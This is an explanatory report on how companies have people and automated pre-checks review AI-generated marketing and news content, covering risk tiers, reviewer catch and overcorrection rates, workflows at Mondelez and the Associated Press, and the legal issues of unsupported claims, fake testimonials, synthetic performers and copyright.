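# Human review of AI-generated content in companies: how brand, legal and AI-governance checks work and what they achieve

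## What is human review of AI-generated content meant to do?

Human review of AI-generated content means having a person check what a generative AI model has produced before a company shows it to anyone outside. A generative model is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction, called a prompt. AI-generated content is material that comes wholly or largely from such a model and that people outside the team will see, such as advertisements, product pages, reports and replies to customers. A model's output can be just as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. The company is responsible for it either way, so companies that use these models usually promise that a person will check the output first.

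The strictest form of check is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must approve, change or reject each item before the company uses it. A sign-off is a named person's record of the decision to release an item. Brand reviewers, who know how the company wants to look and sound, share the reviewing with lawyers. An AI-governance team decides which AI tools staff may use, for what purposes, under which rules and with which records. Few researchers have measured how well brand or legal reviewers do this work, and much of the evidence on human checking comes from medicine, data work and other fields.

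### From prompt to publication

In an invented example, a company that sells a small electric heater wants an advertisement for its web shop. A marketer writes a prompt with the wattage, the price and the tone she wants. The AI model returns several drafts, and she picks the best and changes a word or two. It shows the heater in a living room, with the copy: "Warms any room in three minutes. Cuts heating bills by 40%." An automated pre-check then compares the draft with written rules, such as a list of banned words. A brand reviewer and a lawyer read it, and someone signs off. The advertisement then goes live and may draw complaints.

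A company can have a person review every item, have a person check a sample, or publish and watch what happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar scale and the drawbacks of each position. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, which gives the most control but is slow, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when the volume rises. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, which is faster but requires vigilance that fades over time. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results, so they find out late when an individual customer is harmed.

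Reviewing a small random sample can show roughly how often a model errs, but it leaves most of the faulty content unreviewed. Suppose the model makes 1,000 versions of the heater advertisement for different towns and audiences, and 50 of them are faulty. A reviewer who reads 100 at random will see about five of the faulty ones. Even if she catches all five, about 45 will still reach customers. The error rate in the sample may be reason enough to stop the campaign or rewrite the prompt.

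Companies therefore usually sort content into risk tiers by how much harm an error could do, and assign reviewers according to the tier. The UK Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) puts claims about health, safety or product efficacy in its top tier, for which it suggests several stages of expert review, senior approval and monitoring after publication. The heater advertisement belongs in this tier because of its two claims. If it had only a picture and a slogan, it would fall into the bottom tier, where automated screening and spot checks are enough. Speakers at a law firm's event, summarised in Venable's *AI for Marketing and Brands* (2026), similarly said that legal or compliance staff should approve or reject higher-risk content themselves.

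### What can be wrong with the draft

The simplest fault is a factual error. If the copy lists the heater at 2,000 watts and the specification sheet lists it at 1,200, anyone with the sheet can find the mistake.

An unsupported claim, by contrast, may be true, but the company has no test to back it, as with "cuts heating bills by 40%". ICC's *Responsible AI in marketing* (2026), a guide from the International Chamber of Commerce to its advertising code, says marketers should substantiate claims from an AI tool as they would any other claim. It treats images the same way, because a picture that makes the heater look smaller or more powerful than it is can also mislead.

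AI-generated content may also include copied or infringing material. The living room image may closely resemble a photographer's work, contain a rival's logo, or show a recognisable person who never agreed to appear. A reviewer who has never seen the original photograph will not notice the copying. Marketing-Interactive, a trade news outlet, reports that the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) counts breaches of third-party rights and unintentional copyright infringement among six main risks of AI marketing content.

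Whether tone or imagery is off-brand is mostly a matter of judgement, and two competent reviewers may disagree. A joke that suits a student shop may embarrass a hospital supplier, and it may offend people in some countries but not others.

Whether a disclosure is missing depends on what the audience would believe without it. The ICC wants a label where the audience would otherwise be misled, for instance if a generated "doctor" seems to endorse the product, but does not require one merely because a company used AI. It also warns that a label will not ordinarily make a false claim acceptable. Advertisers seem to agree that disclosure should depend on the risk of misleading people. In the survey behind WFA's *Global brands call for clearer consensus on AI labelling as usage accelerates*, 96% of respondents wanted disclosure of an AI voice that listeners might take for human, compared with 4%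 for decorative backgrounds.

The last fault is a harmful omission. The copy promises warmth in "any room" but doesn't mention that the heater must never be placed in a bathroom. Under the ICC's code, an advertisement can mislead by what it omits as well as by what it states.

### Why omissions are harder to see

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements because the text contains nothing to look up. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that lawyers checking AI-drafted court filings can look up a fabricated citation, but have to redo the research to discover that the draft missed a controlling case.

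Consumer psychologists call people's failure to notice missing information "omission neglect". People judge a product on the features in front of them and form firm opinions even when important information is absent, according to the survey of earlier experiments in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022). Knowing the product category well helps people notice omissions, as does a cue that something may be missing.

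Machine reviewers are much better at catching errors than at noticing omissions, which matters to any company that relies on an automated pre-check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a test in which three older language models repaired answer lists with planted faults. The models caught 71 to 86% of the wrong entries, but the two smaller ones restored only 10 to 15% of the deleted entries. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five needless additions for every faultless list.

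Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same pattern in medicine. They gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one clean and one with a single planted fault, and measured how often the judge scored the faulty note lower. Depending on the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instruction did not make the judges usable for detecting omissions. Listing the facts established in the consultation and checking the note for each one helped, but even the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with something missing.

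Williams may put the point too strongly. In an earlier planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as objective errors. A physician knows what a note on chest pain should contain and probably reads with that list in mind. Similarly, a reviewer can find the missing bathroom warning without redoing all the work, but she needs to know, from experience or a written list, that a heater advertisement should have one.

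### Counting what a reviewer gets right and wrong

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 versions are faulty. One reviewer reads all 1,000 and rejects 30 of the faulty versions, along with 38 that were fine.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 20 (undercorrection) | 30 (caught) | 50 |
| **Sound** | 912 (rightly passed) | 38 (overcorrection) | 950 |
| **Total** | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

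A reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty outputs she identifies as faulty. If she catches 30 out of 50, her rate is 60%. Undercorrection means leaving a faulty output as it is, so her undercorrection rate is 40%. Overcorrection means changing or rejecting a correct output. If she does this to 38 out of 950 correct outputs, her overcorrection rate is 4%. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used these two error rates to score people who checked supposedly AI-generated readings of company emissions tables.

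Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for them. This reviewer handled 942 of the 1,000 items correctly, or 94.2%, but a colleague who approved everything unread would score 95% because most items are sound. A company that tracks only accuracy will therefore prefer the colleague. It will also have trouble noticing its mistake, since nobody sees the 20 faulty acceptances until a customer complains or the company puts known mistakes (seeded errors) into the queue and counts how many the reviewer catches.

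The two rates also help to tell a strict reviewer from a sharp one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues of trouble and has to notice them and tell them apart. Signal detection theory measures sharpness with a number, d′, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies to people deciding whether to accept an AI's recommendation. For a reviewer it is

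d′ = z(catch rate) − z(overcorrection rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. For the reviewer above, that gives 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.0. Now suppose her manager tells her to be stricter, and she catches 80% of the faulty versions. If she has become no sharper, the standard form of the theory puts her overcorrection rate at about 12%. She stops ten more faulty advertisements and throws out about 116 sound ones where she used to throw out 38. To catch more without that price she needs better information, more time or more skill.

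Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, traces the idea to aviation research. He considers it plausible that fluent, assured wording makes the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### What a second reviewer adds

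A reviewer who catches 60% of faulty items lets 20 out of 50 through. If a second reviewer with the same catch rate reads everything the first one accepted, she catches 12 of those 20 and lets 8 through. This assumes that she catches 60% of the items her colleague missed, which is often wrong. If both reviewers miss the same items, all 20 still go out.

The calculation can be wrong even if the two reviewers don't influence each other. Suppose 25 of the faults are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other 25 are hard and each reviewer catches 30%. The average is still 60%, and one reviewer still misses 20 faults. But 17.5 of those are hard, so 12.5 faults remain after the second reviewer, well above the 8 calculated earlier. A third reviewer would reduce the number only to about 8.6.

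In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, so combining different systems helped, whereas running the same model again found nothing new. If the systems had missed errors independently of each other, their reported catch rates imply that almost no errors would have escaped all of them, but seven did, all of them omissions.

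Human reviewers of an AI draft can also miss the same things because they all start from the same text, and its smooth sentences make the same gap easy to overlook. Beck and colleagues point to earlier work on data labelling in which errors were more systematic when people corrected machine suggestions than when they worked unaided. They add that agreement between checkers who saw the same suggestion can overstate quality. Two reviewers' signatures on the heater advertisement are therefore weaker evidence of its quality than they appear to be.

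A colleague's approval may influence a reviewer much as a machine's suggestion does. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. The physicians were not approving advertisements, but a lawyer who opens a file already marked "brand: approved" is in a comparable position. The lawyer and the brand reviewer may also be checking for different things. If the brand reviewer leaves claims to the lawyer, and the lawyer assumes that marketing took the 40% figure from a test report, the claim passes both reviews without anyone checking it.

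### Four purposes that people confuse

Companies expect review to catch errors, but also to improve the content, settle who is responsible and satisfy a rule. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on automated decisions, distinguishes nine roles for the human, including correction, accountability and slowing a process down. Four roles matter most for published content, and a review can fulfil some of them while failing at another. For example, a reviewer might sharpen the heater headline, overlook the missing bathroom warning and sign. The review has then improved the copy, recorded who approved it and completed the procedure, but it has not caught the error that makes the advertisement dangerous.

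Catching errors and improving quality can conflict. If an editor rewrites an accurate sentence to make it livelier, the change counts as overcorrection under the measure in the table, even though it is part of her job if review is meant to improve quality. Her catch rate does not show whether she improves the content, so a company has to compare how readers respond to her version and to the original draft.

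The ICC holds marketers responsible for their advertising whether or not they used AI, and a sign-off assigns that responsibility to a person inside the company. But *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that blaming the human is then scapegoating. For example, a reviewer who has to clear 400 advertisements in an afternoon can take the blame for a bad one without having had a fair chance to stop it.

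Complying with rules is the easiest purpose to serve, because a company can meet many of them on paper. Some laws require or reward human review, and having a person click "approve" on every item may look like compliance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that such a person isn't overseeing anything if she doesn't exercise her own judgement. Williams found a similar problem in the New York courts, where rule-makers had no error rates for legal AI tools and prescribed training, checklists and careful review instead. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes up a harsher criticism, first made of government agencies, that a nominal human check can make a flawed system look legitimate and let its owners escape blame. Crootof and colleagues advise policymakers to be clear about which role they want the human to play, and to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of just adding a person.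 A company that wants to catch errors would therefore need to look at how many items each reviewer gets, what evidence she has besides the draft and whether she can reject the draft in practice.

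## How is a review workflow built in practice?

To put human review into practice, a company has to settle every step from choosing a tool to withdrawing a bad item, including who may use the model, what each reviewer gets to read and who can stop an item. Many written policies leave these decisions open. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, found that newsrooms with AI policies broadly agree on human supervision and verification, but that few of the policies include clear oversight mechanisms and some call for "appropriate" use without defining it.

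### Choosing the tools and writing the brief

Review starts before anyone writes a prompt, when a department asks for a tool and the AI-governance team decides on the request, usually with IT staff and lawyers. The *AI Governance and Risk Management Playbook* (August 2025) from IAB, the US trade association for digital advertising, deals mostly with this stage. It recommends a risk assessment for each new tool, with questions such as whether the tool contains a language model, where it stores what users type and whether the vendor trains on that material. If the vendor plans to add AI features later, the company should assess those too before anyone uses them. IAB also recommends keeping an up-to-date inventory of AI systems and writing policies in language that marketing staff understand.

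This step also includes contracts, and IAB advises checking how far a vendor will cover the company against copyright claims. The security chief of Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies, told Fortune (2025) that AI-made marketing images could expose the company to infringement claims because many providers trained their image models on pictures without the owners' permission.

IAB rates creative tools as lower-risk because it judges risk largely by the personal data a tool handles and its influence on matters like credit or housing. By that standard, the tool that wrote the heater advertisement is low-risk, even though it produced an unsupported claim about heating bills. Approving a tool therefore does little to establish whether any one advertisement is acceptable, and the playbook gives very little guidance on how a person should review and approve a single item.

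Rules about who may use AI also have limits. In May 2026 the New York Times reminded freelancers that they may not submit anything made or altered with generative AI, while its own staff have approved tools, according to Futurism's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning About AI Use*. A week earlier, the paper had corrected an article in which an AI summary of a politician's views appeared as a quotation. One of its own bureau chiefs, who was allowed to use AI tools, had written the article without checking the tool's output.

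Next, a marketer writes the brief for the model, which the reviewer should also see later. For the heater, the brief would contain the specification sheet, the audience and country, the permitted claims with the test report behind each one, and the required warnings. If the marketer gives only the wattage, the price and a tone, the model will make up the rest, and the reviewer will have no list to remind her of the bathroom warning.

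### Generation and the automated pre-check

The marketer or an outside agency now gives the model the brief and brand reference material, such as style guidelines, earlier campaigns and product photographs. Drug companies need tighter control, and PwC's *AI-driven precision and personalization for commercial pharma* describes a library that links the global, regional and local wording of each claim. Templates then fix the size and placement of the text on a product's benefits relative to the text on its risks.

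Reference material goes out of date. If last year's heater drew 2,000 watts and this year's draws 1,200, a model that works from the old campaign will repeat the old figure in the correct brand style, and an automated pre-check that uses the same files will pass it.

The pre-check passes the draft, returns it or flags it for a person. Adobe's *Quality, brand alignment & governance*, a short course for users of its marketing software, teaches them to look at a brand alignment score, run automated checks for readability and compliance, and then have a person review the content. The consultancy EY built a similar tool for its own marketing because people had been interpreting its brand guidelines manually, and reviews were slow and decisions inconsistent. Adobe and EY both sell such systems, so their accounts are better evidence of how companies set up the pre-check than of how well it works.

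A pre-check can miss faults, and it can also flag sound items. Suppose it runs 16 tests, each of which wrongly flags 1% of sound items. If the false alarms are independent, about 15% of sound items (1 − 0.99¹⁶) will trigger at least one. Staff who see that many false alarms will be tempted to click past them. A high score can also mislead, since a draft may match the brand's colours and vocabulary perfectly and still contain the 40% claim.

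### Three risk tiers for the heater company

Someone then has to assign the item to a risk tier. The heater company might use these:

| Tier | What falls in it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Seasonal backgrounds, slogans without a factual claim, new sizes of a released advertisement | Pre-check, then a brand reviewer reads one item in ten |
| Medium | Approved claims in a new setting or language, new pictures of the heater in use | Pre-check, then a brand reviewer reads every item and can call in a lawyer |
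| High | New claims about heat, savings or safety, comparisons with rivals, recognisable people | Pre-check, then a brand reviewer and a lawyer read every item, an engineer confirms the figures and a senior manager signs |

The tiers depend on how new the content is as well as on the harm it could do. In early 2024, Digiday's *With 'Charlie,' Pfizer is building a new generative AI platform* described a marketing platform that labelled content red, yellow or green to show the medical review team where to spend its time. A headline Pfizer had used many times needed little attention, approved language in a new setting needed more, and a new claim needed the most. This saves effort, but if the first reviewers missed an error in the headline, every later use of it gets a lighter check.

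Suppose the heater company produces 1,000 items in a month, of which 700 are low, 250 medium and 50 high. The brand reviewer reads 70 of the low items and all 300 of the others, 370 in total. The lawyer reads the 50 high items. Together they do 420 readings, compared with 2,000 if both read everything.

The saving depends on correct sorting. If 14 of the 700 low-tier items contain a new claim that nobody noticed, a random 10% sample will typically include one or two of them, and the other 12 or 13 will be published unread. Software can look for percentages and words such as "safe", but it will miss a claim made by a picture. The marketer knows the item best, but a deadline may give her a reason to prefer the lower tier. A sensible rule is to sort each item by its riskiest element, move doubtful items to a higher tier, and sort an item again whenever an edit adds a claim.

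Routing also has to account for how much a reviewer can read. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on interviews with 20 news managers and experts in 2026, reports that the Indian publisher Scroll limited how much AI-assisted output its staff are expected to review. Scroll's head of AI product said that people had to check such material very closely and were getting tired. Under such a limit, extra content has to wait or go to another reviewer.

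### Sign-off, records and withdrawal

Whoever signs off needs the final item and the evidence for its claims. Later edits can introduce claims that nobody approved, for example if a designer shortens "up to 40% in our test home" to "40%" to fit a banner. The sign-off should therefore apply to one exact version and lapse when anyone edits it.

IAB expects careful documentation to help a company defend itself if something goes wrong. It recommends recording a system's purpose, its training data, the instructions for its use and its foreseeable misuse. To show how a single heater advertisement was made, the company also needs the prompt, the model version, the reference files, the pre-check results, the tier, the test report and the name of whoever signed. It should keep rejected drafts too, so that it can count what its reviewers caught.

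After publication, marketing and customer service staff watch for complaints and for facts that have changed. IAB advises monitoring the output of consumer-facing AI tools for deception and damage to reputation. But the incident triggers it names are unauthorised disclosure and the loss or misuse of data, which don't cover a false heating claim. The heater company would have to add its own trigger and decide who can take an advertisement down outside working hours. That person must also find every copy, including those on retailers' sites and in other languages, which is slow if nobody recorded which versions contain the claim.

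Monitoring can reveal faults that no reviewer could see in a single item. The BBC's responsible-AI lead gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, which he said would be visible across 10,000 texts but not in one.

### Mondelez's ADA platform

Mondelez has described its workflow in some detail. It developed its platform, ADA (AIDA in some reports), with Accenture and the advertising group Publicis. According to Storyboard18's *Mondelēz International partners with Accenture and Publicis Groupe*, Accenture set up the data systems and was to help with training and adoption, while Publicis was to build the generative part.

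The platform's main users are advertising agencies, because Mondelez makes only about 5% of its content in-house. In Beet.TV's 2026 interview *Gen AI Speeds Content Production for Our Brands*, Michael Lampert, who runs generative AI at Mondelez, said that its employees may write the brief, review the work or approve it, but generally don't operate the platform. Anyone who does must first complete formal training in what generative AI can do and how to write a prompt, and become an authorised user. A "management quartet" oversees the platform, and its members represent business strategy, the link between technology and brands, IT and the legal department.

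When an agency enters a prompt, ADA draws on knowledge bases of brand guidelines, earlier campaigns and older images. A "prompt enhancer" helps with weak prompts. Jon Halvorson, a senior marketing executive at Mondelez, told Knowledge at Wharton that people give the system feedback on its output until the company has a custom model that represents the brand. The reference material doesn't have to cover every product. A colleague told Food Dive in 2025 that staff could generate golden Oreos even though the company had trained the system only on the original black-and-white Oreo.

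The result then goes to a content checker that Mondelez built. Before it can go live, an item must pass about 16 compliance tests on matters such as overconsumption, the depiction of people or celebrities, and the requirements of individual brands. After that, Lampert said, a human makes the final decision.

Mondelez made some of its content rules public in October 2025. KSL's *Oreo-maker Mondelez to use new generative AI tool to slash marketing costs*, a Reuters story, reports that they prohibit content that highlights unhealthy eating habits, vaping or overconsumption, as well as emotionally manipulative language and offensive stereotypes. At that time the company was not putting human likenesses in its AI-generated content. Software can check some of these rules more easily than others. The executive who spoke to Food Dive gave 18 cookies or 15 pieces of chocolate as examples of output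 she couldn't have, and a program can count those items. Emotional manipulation is harder to test for, so that rule probably depends more on the final human reviewer.

In 2025, every item still went through Mondelez's existing manual legal process. The executive said that the built-in rules made this quicker by keeping out wording that the lawyers would have flagged. Mondelez had also kept some riskier brands off the platform, which is a form of risk tiering. It had not yet included Halls cough drops or Belvita biscuits, which make regulated claims, and planned to give the system fixed wordings if it did. It is unclear from Lampert's 2026 description whether the human with the final say is always a lawyer, or how long that person spends on an item.

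The company put the saving at 30% to 50% of the cost of producing marketing content, after investing more than $40 million. Before running costs, the platform would have to replace $80 million to $133 million of conventional production to recover that investment. The executives didn't say whether the saving accounts for reviewers' time.

All these details are company statements. None of the executives gave a catch rate for the 16 tests or for the people who review the content afterward, and no independent measurement was found. The number of tests shows how many kinds of fault Mondelez looks for, but not how reliably it finds them. A test for overconsumption, for example, could catch nearly all the offending images or only half of them.

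### The Associated Press starts with a journalist's work

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, controls the process mainly by limiting what the model may do. AP explained in 2023 that its first rules required staff to treat AI output as unvetted source material and barred them from using ChatGPT for publishable content. It later allowed experiments with Spanish translations and headline suggestions. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* reports that in each case the content begins with an AP journalist's work, and a journalist edits and vets the result. The agency's Spanish-language translation staff check the translations. An editor checks the headlines, according to AP's *Updates to generative AI standards*.

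AP's July 2026 revision, as summarised in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), added early-stage research, transcription and search optimisation to the list of tasks, but a journalist must still review all AI output. News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* describes monthly reviews of the guidelines and an update every six months. A company whose tools change this quickly would struggle with a policy it reviews only once a year.

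The AP translator can compare her version with the English story line by line, so a missing paragraph is easy to spot. The Mondelez reviewer has brand rules and a brief, but no finished original to check an advertisement against. However, AP needs a journalist at the start and end of the process, so its output can't grow much faster than its staff can report and edit. Mondelez accepts a weaker basis for comparison because it wants far more versions than people could make by hand.

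Tani (2026) reported in *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* that the agency's senior product manager for AI had suggested using a model earlier in the workflow, with reporters collecting quotes and the model writing the story. AP replied that the internal discussion didn't reflect its overall position. Under this plan, an editor would have only the reporter's notes to check the story against, which is more work than comparing two finished texts.

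In *AI Transparency*, the BBC rules out directly using generative AI to create news and factual content, except in pilots. *BBC to launch new Generative AI pilots to support news production* (Talfan Davies, 2025) announces one in which AI helps journalists write bullet-point summaries of longer articles. The BBC may publish some material, such as automatic podcast subtitles, without direct human review, but it must then tell the audience that it used AI. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares the BBC with Reuters and The Guardian and concludes that each outlet's use of AI appears to reflect its funding, values and mission. Reuters, for instance, sells fast news and automates parts of its financial reporting, with journalists verifying the output. The comparison is based on public documents, so it shows what the publishers have promised,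 not what they do in practice.

### Every item or a sample

Mondelez and AP both say that a person checks everything, so the amount of reviewing grows with the output. Checking only a sample avoids this, but finding no faults in the sample proves less than people tend to think. Suppose a reviewer who never makes a mistake reads a random 100 of the 1,000 heater advertisements. Each faulty version has a 90% chance of being left out of her sample, so even if 28 of the 1,000 were faulty, she would find none of them about one time in twenty. The company can probably accept 28 faults in seasonal backgrounds, but not 28 missing safety warnings.

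Reviewing a sample is more useful for testing the process than for catching individual errors. If reviewers find the same fault three times, the company can stop the batch and correct the prompt or the reference file, which also fixes the versions nobody read.

### In sequence or in parallel

In 2025, Mondelez ran its checks in sequence, starting with software and ending with lawyers. The main advantage of this order is that expensive reviewers see only items that have passed the cheaper checks. Suppose a brand reviewer sends back 30 of 100 heater advertisements for changes. A lawyer who starts after the changes are made reads 100 finished advertisements. If both reviewers start at the same time, the lawyer reads the 100 drafts and then the 30 revised ones.

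When the brand reviewer and the lawyer check a draft in parallel, neither has to wait for the other, and the lawyer forms his opinion before he sees a colleague's approval. But their edits can conflict, and someone then has to reconcile them. Sequential review can also produce conflicts. If the brand reviewer approves a six-word headline and the lawyer then replaces it with a carefully qualified sentence, the company has to send the text back to her or let him decide on tone.

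### Approving a template

In template review, people approve a template and the parts that may fill it, and software then publishes the combinations without further review. If the heater company has 5 headlines, 8 pictures and 25 town names, reviewers check the template and 38 parts instead of 1,000 advertisements. Reading all 1,000 at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours, so the reviewers could spend an afternoon on the template and still save most of that time.

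Faults in the template also carry over to every version. If the template has no bathroom warning, none of the 1,000 versions will have one. Other faults can arise from how a headline and picture are combined. "Put it wherever you need it" is harmless beside a picture of a living room but dangerous beside one of a bathtub, and that pair would appear in 25 versions, one for each town. The company can guard against this by checking all 40 pairs of headline and picture, which is far less work than checking every version.

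This only works if the parts stay fixed. When a model writes a new headline for each town, the company has 1,000 new texts that nobody has approved. In 2024, CMI Media Group, an agency for drug companies that also appears in Digiday's report, had a tool that could change an advertisement's background with the season. A person still had to approve each variation, but without the in-depth analysis that a new advertisement gets. The agency kept new taglines and claims out of these variations.

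## What do brand, legal and AI-governance reviewers each check?

Brand, legal and AI-governance reviewers can find different faults in the same advertisement. Suppose an advertisement for a sleep supplement shows a woman of about fifty holding the bottle in a sunny kitchen. The caption calls her "Karen, a customer since March", and she says, "I've slept through every night since my first week." Karen is not a real person, and an AI model generated the woman, her quotation, the kitchen and a redrawn bottle from a marketer's prompt and a photograph of the real bottle.

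Companies divide the checking in different ways. This division would cover most of what can go wrong:

| | Brand | Legal | AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | Does it look and sound like us? Does it show the product as it is? Whom might it offend? | Can we prove the claims? May we use this picture, face and voice? Can we own the result? | Did staff use a permitted tool and permitted data? Does the public need a label? |
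| **Evidence** | Style guide, the product itself, past complaints | Test reports, permissions, contracts, prompts, record of human edits | Tool inventory, prompts and uploads, file metadata, incident log |
| **Well placed to catch** | Wrong tone, altered packaging, stereotypes | Unsupported claims, fake testimonials, missing permissions | Unapproved tools, leaked data, missing labels |
| **Likely to miss** | A false claim in a familiar style | A wrong detail in a picture | A false claim from an approved tool |

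### Brand review

The brand reviewer needs the style guide to check Karen's words. To check the image of the bottle, she needs the bottle itself or a current photograph, because a model that redraws a product can change the cap, the number of capsules or the dose on the label. The brand reviewer is more likely than the lawyer to notice these changes because she handles the packaging more often.

Stereotypes are harder to judge from one item. Few people would object to one portrayal of a tired woman in a kitchen. But if a company generates 40 customers and puts every woman in a kitchen and every man in an office, the pattern is obvious only to someone who sees the whole set. Kibby's *The ethical use of AI in advertising* reviewed AI policies from advertising bodies and large marketing companies and found five recurring risks: bias, invented facts, privacy, intellectual property and confusion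 over whether something is AI-generated.

The brand reviewer also has to guess how the public will react, and advertisers seem to guess badly. PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%* (2026) reports research by IAB and Sonata Insights in which 82% of advertisers believed consumers felt positive about AI-generated advertisements, but only 45% of Gen Z and Millennial consumers felt that way. Karen's audience is older, so even the 45% figure may not apply to it. The reviewer would probably learn more by showing the draft to a few likely buyers than by asking her colleagues.

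The brand reviewer can miss a claim that sounds normal. Supplement advertisements often feature people who sleep better, so Karen's sentence fits the style.

### Can the company prove what Karen says?

A lawyer first considers what viewers will conclude. Karen speaks only for herself, but many viewers will conclude that the capsules stop people waking at night within a week. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wants "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about supplements' health benefits, according to its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*. *FTC Overhauls and Expands 25-Year-Old Health Products Advertising Compliance Guide* (2023), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, explains that the agency suggests randomised, controlled human trials and looks at the evidence as a whole.

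The lawyer therefore needs the study itself, not just a marketing summary. She must check that the trial used the same ingredient at the same dose and measured waking at night, not just the time people took to fall asleep. Adding "results may vary" in small type is unlikely to stop the claim from misleading people. Jones Day explains that the FTC judges a disclosure by the overall impression the advertisement leaves, and that the disclosure fails if even a significant minority of consumers are misled.

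The quotation is a separate problem. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has prohibited businesses from creating a testimonial that materially misrepresents that the speaker exists or has used the product. Karen's quotation misrepresents both. NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) lists AI-generated fake reviews among the things the rule covers. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a model letter to suspected violators, puts the civil penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. An advertising agency that writes a fake testimonial can also be liable.

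FTC staff say in published answers to businesses that an AI avatar's testimonial breaks the rule only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. If a real customer had told the company that she had slept through every night since her first week, an avatar could perhaps speak her words, although the staff warn that using one might still be deceptive under the general law. The lawyer would need the customer's own statement and a reason to believe it, and would still need the trial. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, points out that the FTC does not consider it enough for a testimonial to be a truthful account from an actual customer.

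Supplement sellers have reason to take this seriously. In May, Simpson Thacher's newsletter *The Ad Standard* (2026) reported that the FTC had invoked the rule against a supplement maker over fake reviews. The August issue said that health claims aimed at children and teenagers remain a high-risk area, and reported class actions over ingredient claims such as "hypoallergenic".

### Rights in pictures, faces and voices

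A stock photograph normally comes with a licence, and often with signed consent from the person pictured. A generated picture has neither, so the lawyer has to check how the marketer made it. A prompt to imitate a rival's campaign is a warning sign. Lawyers at Venable's event said that such prompts could become evidence in court, and that regulators have begun asking companies for their prompts.

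If the picture resembles someone else's work, the company may hope to rely on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. That defence can take a long time to settle. In a copyright case against Tesla, a federal court expected a proper assessment of fair use no earlier than summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026). By then, the company has usually spent heavily on lawyers.

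Karen's face may belong to nobody, or it may be recognisable as a real woman's, and New York treats the two cases differently. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer", defined as one who is not recognisable as any identifiable real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) explains that the law took effect in June 2026 and covers any company whose advertisements reach New York consumers, wherever it is based. If people recognise the woman, the state's existing rights over a person's likeness may apply, and the company would need her permission.

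The act exempts audio advertisements, so New York would not require a label if Karen spoke her line on the radio, but the testimonial would still be fake under the FTC's rule. Hilfer (2026), in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, reports that the state has also updated its requirements for using dead people's images. She adds that a presidential executive order makes it unclear whether federal law will override these state laws.

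Advertisers often don't make their own advertisements, so their contracts with agencies should require the agency to report any use of AI. New York's duty applies only to someone with "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. An advertiser whose agency never mentions that Karen is AI-generated may therefore escape the penalty, but it cannot review a risk it doesn't know about.

### Can the company own the result?

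If a rival copies Karen's picture, copyright may not help. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. Writing prompts does not meet that standard, but creatively changing the output or arranging it with other material can. The office wants each case analyzed individually, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Government Report Addresses Copyrightability of AI Works*. The company could probably protect a headline that its copywriter wrote, and perhaps the layout, but copyright would not stop the rival from reusing the unaltered face.

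The courts have not fully settled how much human control is enough for copyright. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler said his system had created the picture on its own, which is not how marketers usually work. Allen v. Perlmutter is closer to their practice, because Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to refine an image. He sued when the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it, and he argues that an AI tool is no different from a camera (Mondaq, *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*). In January 2026 the government asked the court to decide the case in its favour without a trial (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*).

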